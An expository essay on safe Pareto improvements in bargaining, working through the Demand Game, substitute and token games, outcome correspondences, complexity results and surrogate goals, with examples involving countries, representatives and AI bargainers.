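# Safe Pareto improvements in bargaining between agents with incompatible demands

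## Incompatible demands and what counts as a safe improvement

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the way parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained without it. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for situations in which the parties have no way to agree beforehand on who should give way, so they may demand more than there is to share and end up in a fight they all dislike.

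### The Demand Game

Their example concerns a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Neither country cared about the desert until geologists found oil there. Each can now demand the desert by sending an army to occupy it, or yield it and use the army only to guard existing territory. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
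| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff and the second is Bobbesia's. A payoff measures how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. When chance affects the outcome, players average the payoffs, weighted by probability. The full table in the paper gives each country two more actions, in which it leaves its army at home. Every armed action gives a country a higher payoff than every unarmed one, whatever the other country does, so neither has a reason to go unarmed. Only the four cells above therefore matter for the *default*, which is how the players would play if nobody arranged anything else.

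One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if no player gets less and at least one gets more. All three peaceful outcomes are Pareto improvements on war, since even a country that yields to a demand gets 0 instead of −3. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no feasible outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. The three peaceful outcomes are efficient because moving from any of them to another leaves one of the countries with less.

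The countries could also choose an outcome by *lottery*, a random draw that both observe and that determines what each does (game theorists call this a correlated strategy). If a fair coin gives the desert to Aliceland on heads and to Bobbesia on tails, each country gets 1 on average. No lottery over these four cells gives the countries more than 2 in total.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. "Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields" is one, because Aliceland would drop from 2 to 1 by yielding as well, and Bobbesia would drop from 0 to −3 by demanding as well. The reverse, in which Bobbesia demands and Aliceland yields, is another. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either country could get 2 by demanding the whole desert. War, the worst outcome in the game, is not one either, because each country would do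 better to yield if it knew the other would demand.

### Why capable players still clash

The two countries can end up in conflict because neither knows whether the other will demand. Suppose Aliceland thinks that Bobbesia will demand with probability q. Demanding then gives Aliceland 2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q on average, and yielding gives it 1 − q, so demanding is better whenever q is below 1/4. If each country thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will demand, each expects 1.5 from demanding and 0.9 from yielding. Both therefore send armies, which is the best choice given what each believes, but their beliefs are wrong.

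Better reasoning doesn't obviously remove the problem. Both countries can see that a sensible opponent who expects a demand will yield, so the reasoning supports either equilibrium equally well. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, point out that even arbitrarily capable agents may start from different beliefs, or take different shortcuts where they cannot compute everything. The two countries lack a shared rule for choosing among equilibria, and each has a reason to favour a rule that picks the one it prefers. Game theorists call this the problem of *equilibrium selection*.

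Symmetry is the most natural tie-breaker in the Demand Game, but it still leaves some risk of war. One might argue that both countries should expect symmetric play because the game is symmetric. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each country demands with probability 1/4, the value at which demanding and yielding have the same expected payoff. War then breaks out with probability 1/16, and each country gets 3/4 on average, which is less than the coin toss would give it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also say that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity. Some games have a single equilibrium that stands out to everyone, but in many others it is unclear which one the players should expect.

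A general result supports this pessimism. Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, proved that, for two broad classes of games, no method of selecting among equilibria can meet three mild-looking conditions together. Roughly, a lone player should maximise their own payoff; the selection for some of the players should stay the same once the others have fixed their parts of it; and the method should always select something. The theorem is about general methods, so two neighbours with an old custom of "first flag planted keeps the land" can still follow their custom. But the theorem makes it less likely that theorists will find a rule that all bargainers without a custom must accept. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, go further and call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable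 problem".

A country that demands the desert demands all of it. When the players can divide the prize, the standard model is the Nash demand game. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) models negotiation as a game in which the players act independently. In its simplest form, both players name a share at the same time. If the shares add up to no more than the whole, each player gets what they named. Otherwise, both get the conflict outcome. This game has far more equilibria, because any two shares that add up to exactly the whole form one. For example, if one player is going to ask for 40%, the other does best to ask for 60%.

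DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example in which timing causes incompatible demands. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before finding out, and the demands then add up to 120%. Each side may still prefer not to add an exception that could help, such as "I demand 60%, unless I learn that you have made an incompatible demand," because a bargainer who is known to back down invites high demands.

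Some bargaining models have a single equilibrium. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), both players choose how tough to be, greater toughness always carries a risk of breakdown, and the only equilibrium is an even split. If one player is more risk-averse, that player gets less. This prediction is useful to players who know they are in this model and expect each other to act on it, but two parties who disagree about how the other side reasons can't rely on it.

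### The definition of a safe improvement

An SPI leaves the selection problem unsolved and limits the damage from it. To define one, let p be a *profile*: a list with one way of playing for each player. An entry in the list can be a plain action such as "demand", an instruction to a negotiator, or a computer program that reacts to the other side. Write U(p) for the payoffs that result, one for each player. An SPI is a transformation f that turns each profile p into another profile f(p), such that

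U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every player and every profile p.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses this form and adds that some player must get strictly more for at least one profile, since otherwise doing nothing would qualify. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version is narrower. In it, the players leave the game to negotiators, do not know how the negotiators will play, and change only the game that the negotiators face. The change is an SPI if the new result is certain to be at least as good for every player as the old one. This certainty requirement plays the same role as "every profile p".

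The strength of the guarantee depends on which strategy profiles count as possible defaults. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, but each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so everyone expects both to defect. Mutual defection is therefore the only default to check, and a plain agreement to cooperate is safe relative to it. In the Demand Game, nobody can rule out any of the four outcomes, and a plain agreement is not safe. Suppose a treaty has both countries yield, for payoffs of 1 each. Both gain 4 if the default would have been war, but Aliceland loses 1 if the default would have been that it demands and Bobbesia yields.

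Making war less terrible can fail too, in a less obvious way. Suppose the countries ban their worst weapons, so that war gives each of them −2 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. No cell of the table gets worse, but demanding is now the better choice for any country that puts the chance of facing a demand below 1/3, where the old threshold was 1/4. If Aliceland puts this chance at 30%, it yields before the ban, expecting 0.7 against 0.5 from demanding. After the ban it demands, expecting 0.8. If Bobbesia was going to demand all along, the ban leaves both countries worse off, because it replaces a peaceful outcome worth 0 to Aliceland and 2 to Bobbesia with a war worth −2 to each.

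A safe improvement must therefore make conflict less harmful while keeping the players bargaining as though it were as harmful as before. DiGiovanni describes the leading examples of SPIs this way. Each side demands or yields as it otherwise would, and only the outcome of incompatible demands changes, for instance from a war to a lottery for the territory.

The definition compares outcomes after the fact and requires that, if everyone adopts f, nobody ends up worse off than under the original p. It doesn't guarantee that a self-interested player would choose to adopt f, because a player may worry that the others will pick a more aggressive p once they know that a clash would do less harm.

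### Safe improvements and improvements on average

A more familiar way to look for a better deal is to work out what each player can expect from the default on average, then find a lottery that gives everyone more on average. If both countries in the Demand Game were certain to play the symmetric equilibrium, each would expect 3/4, so a coin toss for the desert, worth 1 to each on average, would be an improvement for both. But it would not be a safe improvement, because with probability 3/16 Aliceland would have demanded while Bobbesia yielded. Aliceland would then have received 2 by default, and would have reason to regret agreeing to the coin toss.

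Regret after the fact might be acceptable, but finding the averages is a larger difficulty. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, list three obstacles. It may be quite unclear how the players would play by default. The players may have views on this but disagree. They may also misreport their views, because a player who claims to expect a victory is also telling the other side to back down.

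The second obstacle alone can rule out every lottery. In the earlier example, two countries each put the chance of facing a demand at 10%. Each expects 1.5 from the default and will refuse anything less. Together they want 3, but no lottery over the four cells gives them more than 2 in total. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives a richer example, in which melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. A country that sends its navy while the other only announces a claim gets 5, and both expect to be that country. No outcome is worth more than 7 in total, so they cannot agree on any single plan, although both would be far better off without the naval war that may follow.

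An SPI makes the calculation unnecessary. If f(p) is at least as good as p for a player whatever p turns out to be, then it is at least as good on average under any probabilities the player assigns to the possible p. Two players with contradictory forecasts can therefore both accept it, and so can a player with no forecast at all. Economists call the lack of a forecast Knightian uncertainty, and Oesterheld and Conitzer designed SPIs for this case, requiring that an attempted improvement bring no regret even in the worst case. The argument relies on dominance, the rule that a player should take an option that does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. It holds only if the players' forecasts of p stay the same when f becomes available, a condition the weapons ban did not meet.

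The safety requirement also excludes many deals that reasonable people would sign. Players who share a forecast, and trust each other's word about it, can often do well with an ordinary agreement that is not an SPI.

### Safe improvements and fair division

Bargainers could also agree to apply a rule of fairness, but there are several reasonable rules to choose from. Suppose two towns have ten units of water to divide, each usable unit is worth 1 to the town that gets it, and the second town can use only five. Without a deal, both get nothing. The Nash bargaining solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains, which gives each town 5 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Since the first town could get 10 and the second 5, they receive 6⅔ and 3⅓ units. If each town sincerely holds to the rule that favours it and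 asks only for its fair share under that rule, their demands add up to 11⅔ units, more than the ten available.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) identifies this same pair of rules as one way cooperation can break down even when everyone's payoffs are known. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls the general problem *normative disagreement*, meaning a difference over the principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. The paper finds that the problem arises in asymmetric bargaining problems but not in games where the players' interests coincide.

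With an SPI, neither town has to give up its rule. Each still makes the demand it thinks fair, and the SPI changes only what happens when the demands are incompatible. The towns may still disagree about which of several safe improvements to use, since some will favour one town more than others do. An SPI also doesn't correct an unfair default. If Bobbesia would always have yielded the desert to Aliceland, the default is already efficient, and every safe improvement leaves Bobbesia with its payoff of 0.

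## Giving the negotiators a less harmful version of the same game

In the original construction of a safe Pareto improvement, the two countries have their negotiators play a version of the game in which a clash does no damage, rather than draw lots. They set up this version so that the negotiators bargain as they would have anyway.

### The Demand Game without armies

Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, because it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own. Alice leads Aliceland's commission and Bob leads Bobbesia's. Alice and Bob are the *representatives*. By default, each parliament tells its representative to make whatever demands seem best for the country. The instructions are public and bind the representatives as a contract would.

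Each representative has four actions: to demand the desert or yield it, and to do either with an army or without one. A country that demands without an army sends only its leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| | Bob demands, armed | Bob yields, armed | Bob demands, unarmed | Bob yields, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
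| **Alice yields, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice demands, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice yields, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the payoffs of 5 and −5. The four cells at the bottom right, where neither country has an army, match the four at the top left except when both countries demand the desert. Each then gets 1 instead of −3, because they cannot fight a war.

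To improve on the default, both parliaments forbid their representatives to raise an army. They also tell them to treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as a war, for instance by promising to pay them according to this table:

| | Bob demands, unarmed | Bob yields, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands, unarmed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice yields, unarmed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This *substitute game* has fewer actions than the base game, and the payoffs that guide the representatives differ from those the countries care about. Alice and Bob face the same dilemma as before. If both demand, they lose pay, but their countries get 1 each.

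The ban on armies would not be safe without the change in pay. With the true payoffs, if Bob demands, Alice gets 1 from an unarmed demand and 0 from yielding. If Bob yields, she gets 2 from demanding and 1 from yielding. She would therefore always demand, and so would Bob. Each country would get 1 every time, which is no safer than a treaty under which both countries yield.

Each parliament must also make its instruction depend on the other's. If Bobbesia disarmed regardless of what Aliceland did, Aliceland could send its army and collect 5. Players need a way to make and verify such conditional promises, which is a separate problem.

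### Two assumptions about the representatives

The parliaments don't know how Alice and Bob would have played the base game, so they need two assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another to conclude that neither country can lose from the switch.

The first concerns *strictly dominated* actions. One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other side does. Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action does not change how they play the remaining game. Alice and Bob would therefore play the four-action game exactly as they would play a game with only the two armed actions.

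The second assumption concerns games that are the same except for their labels. Two games are *isomorphic* if renaming the actions and rescaling the payoffs turns one into the other. In symbols, for every player i and every combination of actions a,

uᵢ(a) = λᵢ u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ,

where Φ renames each player's actions, λᵢ is a positive number and cᵢ is any constant. Rescaling of this kind leaves every comparison between gambles as it was, so a player has no reason to act differently after it. The assumption is that representatives play isomorphic games in the same way once all strictly dominated actions are gone. The armed corner and the substitute game are isomorphic without any rescaling (λᵢ = 1 and cᵢ = 0): "demand, armed" becomes "demand, unarmed", and likewise for yielding.

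Together, the two steps link the base game to the substitute game. If Alice would have demanded with an army, she demands without one, and if she would have yielded, she still yields. The same holds for Bob. When at least one would have yielded, the countries get what they would have got by default. When both would have demanded, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

### Outcome correspondence

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise this reasoning with *outcome correspondences*. Let Π(G) be the outcome that the representatives reach if they play game G. An outcome correspondence from game G to game H is a rule Φ that assigns to each outcome of G a set of outcomes of H, such that Π(H) is certain to lie in Φ(Π(G)). If the set contains one outcome, the players could infer the result in H from the result in G. A larger set makes the inference less precise. An empty set means that the representatives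 never reach that outcome of G, which is how the dominance assumption enters the formalism. A correspondence from G to H and another from H to K can be combined into one from G to K.

A correspondence is *Pareto-improving* if it maps each outcome only to outcomes that are at least as good for every player. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a substitute game is an SPI on the base game if and only if there is a Pareto-improving correspondence from the base game to the substitute.

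To prove the equivalence, first suppose that such a correspondence exists. The new outcome must then lie in a set of outcomes that are all at least as good for everyone as the old one, so the substitute game is an SPI. Conversely, suppose that the substitute game is an SPI, and assign to each outcome of the base game all outcomes of the substitute game that are at least as good for everyone. By the definition of an SPI, the substitute game's actual outcome always lies in the assigned set, so this assignment is a correspondence of the required kind.

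The theorem is thus close to a restatement of the definition, and it cannot make an improvement safe by itself. But it does show that players who want to establish an SPI have to defend some belief about how play in the two games is related.

### Why substitute games can be hard to find

Under the two assumptions, the search for a substitute game can be mechanical. The first step is to delete strictly dominated actions from the base game until none remain. The second is to match each surviving action to an action of the base game, using no action twice, so that every outcome maps to one that is at least as good for all players. If such a match exists, the substitute game consists of the matched actions, and each outcome has the payoffs of the outcome it replaces.

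In the Demand Game, two of each country's four actions survive. Those two can be matched to the four in 12 ways, which makes 144 combinations for both countries. Only two of the 144 pass the test. One changes nothing, and the other is the disarmament described above. The number of possible matches grows very quickly in larger games. If ten actions out of twenty survive, each player has about 670 billion.

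Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the general problem is *NP-complete*, even with two players. Anyone can quickly check a proposed match, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every game, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether one network contains a copy of another, which was already known to be NP-complete. A payoff table can encode a network, with each cell recording whether two points are connected. Finding a better copy of the reduced game inside the base game then amounts to finding the smaller network inside the larger one.

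This result concerns the worst case. If a game has m actions and l survive the deletion, the search takes on the order of mˡ steps, which is manageable when l is small. For many games the more serious limit is that the base game must already contain a harmless version of the conflict with the same structure. If the countries had only their armed actions, no substitute game would help them. Players who can use a token game, in which a rule fixed in advance translates moves into real outcomes, don't need such a version in the base game, and for them the search is easy.

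### When representatives might treat the two games differently

Representatives can satisfy both assumptions without contradiction. To show this, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns an infinitely long book. Each page describes one game without strictly dominated actions and lists a move to play. Every such game is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page. To play a game, the representative deletes the dominated actions, finds the matching page and translates the listed move back into the original game's labels. Two representatives who do this satisfy both assumptions, whatever moves their books list.

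Human negotiators may consider more than a payoff table. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out because of its name or history. Suppose that by custom a head of state never backs down in person. Bob might then yield when armies face each other but demand when only leaders do. If Alice demands in both games, Aliceland gets 2 by default and only 1 in the substitute game, so the switch was not safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should count as additional information, separate from the actions and payoffs that define the game. The assumption would then not apply, or the players would have to translate the context along with the actions. This reply preserves the assumption but limits it to fewer cases, and players must still judge whether the context matters in their own case.

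A representative's motives can cause the same trouble. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no interests that conflict with their instructions. If Alice is a patriot who cares more about Aliceland than about her pay, she will notice that an unarmed clash does her country no harm and will make her demand every time. Pay may also be too weak an incentive, since few contracts could make a commissioner fear losing a bonus as much as she would fear a war. The assumption is more plausible for the software representatives they also consider, whose goals are set by a publicly verifiable contract.

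A game with symmetries can be isomorphic to itself under a renaming of its actions. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, one can rename rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock. If representatives had to respect every renaming, those that play rock would also have to play paper in the same game. The assumption therefore requires them to respect only one of the possible renamings. The players don't need to know which one, because if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are.

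The dominance assumption has a long history in game theory and few critics, but it depends on the representatives choosing once, at the same time, and without making further promises. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, or one in which the representatives can make binding commitments, cooperation may be sensible even though defection strictly dominates it in a single round. The assumption also can't be extended to *weakly* dominated actions, which never do better than some alternative and do worse in at least one case. In some games the result of deleting such actions depends on the order of deletion, so the extended assumption would contradict itself.

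But the two assumptions are sometimes too weak to prove an improvement that looks obvious. Suppose Alice has a second way of demanding with an army that differs from the first only slightly, and only when Bob is unarmed. Alice now has three rows in the armed corner and two in the unarmed corner. No SPI follows unless we also assume that players can ignore duplicate actions.

Even if both assumptions hold, the substitute game is only guaranteed to do at least as well as telling the representatives to play the base game. The parliaments have many other instructions to choose from, a gap that Oesterheld raised and DiGiovanni later discussed. If Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia will back down, it may prefer to order Alice to demand the desert with an army in all circumstances, and the definition of an SPI doesn't rule this out.

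### Inferring improvements from other assumptions

Players may hold beliefs about how games correspond that go beyond dominance and relabelling. In 2025, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked what follows from such beliefs in general. In their setting, someone with a stake in the result, such as a friend of the players or the designer of an auction, chooses which game a group of agents will play. Each game is a variable whose value is the outcome the agents would reach, and each belief is a constraint on a pair of variables. Together, the variables and constraints form a *binary constraint structure*. One game is a *safe improvement* on another if its outcome is better in every assignment of outcomes that satisfies all the constraints.

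One of their examples has two games in which each player can be ambitious or cautious:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both ambitious** | 8, 8 | 9, 8 |
| **Only player 1 ambitious** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Only player 2 ambitious** | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Both cautious** | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Every difference between the games makes ambition more attractive, so a player who would be ambitious in the first game would plausibly be ambitious in the second, while a cautious player might switch or stay cautious. This belief alone does not make the second game safe, since two players who would have got 7 each could end up with 1 and 3 if only player 1 switches. If one also believes that the players always reach a Nash equilibrium without randomising, then they are either both ambitious or both cautious, and the second game is at least as good for both in every remaining case. Safety always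 depends on beliefs like these, and Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves find the equilibrium belief questionable in games with several equilibria.

Their main results concern how hard such inferences are. Deciding whether an arbitrary finite collection of beliefs implies a safe improvement is *co-NP-complete*, about as hard as proving that a large puzzle has no solution. Simple rules, such as chaining two correspondences, reversing one, or combining two beliefs about the same pair of games, will miss some valid conclusions. But with the dominance and isomorphism assumptions, and with the two beliefs in the example, applying these rules repeatedly finds every valid conclusion, and does so quickly. These assumptions share a property called *max-closedness*, which means that the outcomes within each game can be ranked so that, whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows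 the pair made of the higher-ranked outcome from each game.

Inference is quick when someone supplies a finite list of games. The earlier NP-completeness result concerns finding a substitute game, which is harder because parliaments that can choose any set of actions and write any payoffs into their instructions have infinitely many games to search.

### Surrogate goals

In the Demand Game, both countries change their instructions, but sometimes a change by one side is enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that choose between two projects and share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal the resource, so robot 2 guards it, which lowers both robots' payoffs. If robot 1's owner forbids theft, robot 2 has no reason to guard. But the ban also changes robot 1's payoffs from the choice of project, and robot 2's owner may fear that this will lead to a worse choice for them. Robot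 1's owner therefore gives it the payoffs it would have had under theft and guarding, so that the robots choose between the projects as before.

A *surrogate goal* applies a similar one-sided change to threats. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the name the next year in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann suggested that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to the things it cares about, in the hope that anyone threatening the agent will target that goal instead of the original ones.

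Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 from a shipping firm and threatens to burn down a warehouse worth 50 to it. Carrying out the threat would cost him 2, because he might be caught. The firm gives in with probability 70%. It now makes its negotiator care as much about a heap of the blackmailer's own straw as about the warehouse, and give in with the same probability if he threatens to burn the straw. Burning the straw would cost him 1 and the firm nothing. His expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 from threatening the warehouse and 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7 from threatening the straw, so he threatens the straw. The firm's expected loss falls from 22 to 7, because it no longer loses a warehouse when it refuses to pay.

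The firm can get this result without changing its negotiator's values, as long as the negotiator responds to threats in a way that DiGiovanni calls *concession equivalence*. A policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. In the example, α is 2. If the threatener is certain that the target will keep to the policy, an α barely above 1 is enough to make him prefer the surrogate threat. If he has doubts, a larger α can compensate him for the risk that a surrogate threat will fail. DiGiovanni calls the arrangement only approximately an SPI, since a threatener whose threats now cost less to carry out might demand slightly more. He also likens the Demand Game construction to a surrogate goal on both sides, since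 each representative comes to dislike a harmless clash as much as a war.

The firm must give in to straw threats often enough, but not too often. If it gave in only 60% of the time, the blackmailer could expect 5.6 from such a threat and would go back to threatening the warehouse. If it gave in 80% of the time, he would expect 7.8, and blackmail would pay better than before.

The firm may not know enough to find the right rate. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a main obstacle, because the target often cannot tell how attractive each kind of threat is to the threatener. Suppose that some blackmailers would be ridiculed for burning their own straw, and would lose 4 as a result. At a rate of 70% they expect only 5.8 from threatening the straw, so they still threaten the warehouse. The firm would have to give in to straw threats more than 74%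 of the time to make them switch, and it would then pay the other blackmailers more often than necessary. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models cases where only the threatener knows how much he would lose by carrying out each threat. He concludes that it can be hard both to draw threats to the surrogate and to achieve "threatener-neutrality", which roughly means that threateners have the same amount to gain as before.

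### Changed preferences as a way to commit

The economist Amartya Sen in 1974, and later Werner Raub in 1990, had already studied, for a different purpose, how players can improve their situation by changing preferences. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player can give a representative new preferences, under which it would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, but would still rather defect against a defector. If both players do this, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium that both representatives prefer to mutual defection. If only one does, both representatives still defect. A player therefore risks nothing by changing the representative's preferences, and gains if the other player does the same.

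The new preferences act as a conditional promise, "I will cooperate if you will", so Oesterheld and Conitzer group Sen's and Raub's proposals with other methods of making binding agreements. In their own construction, the changed payoffs keep the representatives bargaining as before, and a separate conditional commitment secures the agreement. Raub also assumes that the players know what would happen by default, which is reasonable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Aliceland and Bobbesia do not know this.

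## Replacing conflict with a lottery over efficient outcomes

If two countries can commit to act on the result of a symbolic game, they don't need a harmless copy of the base game's armed conflict. Their representatives can bargain using moves with no direct effects, and if both demand the desert, the countries carry out a randomly chosen peaceful outcome instead of going to war.

### The parts of a token game

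Oesterheld and Conitzer define a *token game* as a triple (Aˢ, uˢ, uᵉ). Aˢ is the set of token actions, and uˢ gives the payoffs the representatives act on. A rule fixed in advance translates the token result into a real outcome, and uᵉ gives the payoffs the original players receive from that outcome. The players may choose uˢ freely, but uᵉ must be feasible, meaning that some lottery over the outcomes of the base game yields those payoffs on average.

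In the Demand Game, Alice and Bob each have two token actions, "demand" and "yield". The other two components look like this if the countries use a fair coin:

| Token result | Payoffs the representatives act on | Payoffs the countries receive |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 on average |
| Alice demands, Bob yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Alice yields, Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

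Alice and Bob choose their tokens without seeing each other's choice, for instance by writing them on slips of paper and revealing them at the same time. If at least one slip reads "yield", the countries do what is written on the slips. If both read "demand", the countries toss the coin. On heads, Aliceland occupies the desert and Bobbesia yields, and on tails the reverse happens.

The coin can be replaced by any draw that gives the desert to Aliceland with probability a, gives it to Bobbesia with probability b, and has both countries yield with probability c, where a + b + c = 1. Aliceland then gets 2a + c on average and Bobbesia gets 2b + c. These payoffs add up to 2, and neither can fall below 0, so any such draw is better than war for both. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example sets c = 1, so if both countries demand the desert, the outcome is mutual yielding. The countries must agree on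 the odds before play begins, and each would like odds that favour it.

Alice and Bob's token game is isomorphic to the armed part of the base game, so the argument for the substitute game's safety also applies to it.

### Why the representatives' payoffs still include the cost of war

Alice must bargain as if war would follow if both sides demand, although everyone knows that a coin toss would follow instead. If she and Bob acted on their countries' true payoffs, both would always demand. The same would happen if armies were banned without the change in pay. Worse odds in the draw would hardly deter them. Suppose that Aliceland were certain to lose the draw, and that Bob demands with probability q. Alice would get 2(1 − q) by demanding and 1 − q by yielding, so demanding would still be better unless she was sure that Bob would demand too.

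Countries that send representatives can avoid this by setting the representatives' pay. A government that bargains for itself has no separate payoff to set, since it knows the real consequences of a double demand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study token games for such players, who act on their real payoffs. They prove that if two or more of the payoff pairs the players might reach by default are already efficient, no such token game can be both isomorphic to the original and better for someone.

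In the Demand Game, for example, the two games are isomorphic only if each of Aliceland's payoffs v becomes mv + b, with m positive and the same m and b throughout. The three peaceful outcomes are efficient, so a safe improvement can't change Aliceland's payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. This requires m = 1 and b = 0, which also keeps the payoff of −3 unchanged, so a double demand must remain as bad as war. This assumption therefore gives two governments that play the Demand Game themselves no basis for expecting to bargain as before if they replace war with a coin toss.

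Such players can do better when the default outcomes leave more room for improvement. In the seaway dispute from the same paper, each country can claim either the disputed part of the waterway or all of it, and can either send its navy or merely make an announcement. By default, both claim only the disputed part. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both announce, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war and get −10 each. One country's control of the full waterway is worth 8 to it and −1 to the other, a larger total than in any default outcome. The players can therefore use lotteries to replace each default payoff v with 0.6v + 2, so 5 stays at 5, 0 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 3.2.

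By the same formula, −10 must become −4. (The paper's table has −5.5 here, which does not fit the formula.) The countries can produce −4 by tossing a coin to choose between joint control and a real war. They have to fight half the time, because a milder penalty would change how they bargain. Countries that bargain through representatives don't need to fight, since they can write the penalty into the representatives' pay.

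Players without representatives have other ways to penalize a clash without making it destructive. In 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld considered players who can promise to destroy some of their own payoff ("burning utility") or to pay each other. In their tests on random two-player games, both options made safe improvements more common, and payments helped most. Neither option solves the Demand Game. Burning utility helps two players only if at most one of their default payoff pairs is already efficient. With payments, every default outcome with the highest possible total payoff must stay fixed, and all three peaceful outcomes have that total, which is 2.

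Their third method does apply to the Demand Game. If the players kept what they save by not fighting, clashes would become attractive again, so they sell an outsider a contract that promises the savings to its holder. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia agree that, whatever the token result, both will really yield and then settle up in money. If Alice demanded and Bob yielded, Bobbesia pays Aliceland 1, which gives the usual payoffs of 2 and 0. If both demanded, each country pays the contract holder 4 and is left with 1 − 4 = −3, as in a war. The holder receives 8, so a buyer who puts the chance of a double demand at 1/16, as in the symmetric equilibrium, values the contract in advance at 8/16 = 1/2. If the buyer pays that much and the countries split it equally, each gains 1/4 whatever the token result.

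Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the game isomorphic to the original, so the sale is a safe improvement for the countries. The buyer is placing a bet and needs to forecast how likely a clash is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add three conditions. Before the sale, the players may commit only to the token game, because they could otherwise raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no influence on play. The price must stay secret until play is over, since it would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. The method also assumes that players can convert their payoffs into money without loss. This is a strong assumption when the payoff is the harm of a war, and a country that owes the equivalent of a lost war may well refuse to pay.

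If players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they need neither tokens nor the isomorphism assumption. They can promise to act on the revealed defaults and change the outcome only where it would have been bad. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper gives the example of a player who has announced that they will copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. When every player can reveal their default, a safe improvement exists whenever some outcome they might reach by default is inefficient. But a player who knows that the others will act on the revealed default may choose a different one to reveal, so the promise's reliability depends on the evidence that the default is genuine.

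### Why nobody has to estimate the chance of war

Like the substitute game, the token game changes the countries' payoffs only when the default would have been war. In those cases, each country gains 4 on average, so a country that thinks the chance of war is w expects to gain 4w, which is never negative.

In the earlier example, two countries each put the chance of facing a demand at 10% and expect 1.5 from demanding. Replacing war with the fair coin raises this expected payoff to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The token game doesn't guarantee either country a particular payoff, so both can agree to it while holding contradictory beliefs. In this case both representatives demand and the countries toss the coin. The toss gives each country 1 on average, which is less than the 1.9 it expected but 4 more than it would have got from war.

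A country that is certain of peace expects neither a gain nor a loss. Even the worst odds are acceptable by this standard. If the draw always gave the desert to Bobbesia, Aliceland would still expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, which is more than 1.5. But Aliceland might hold out for better odds.

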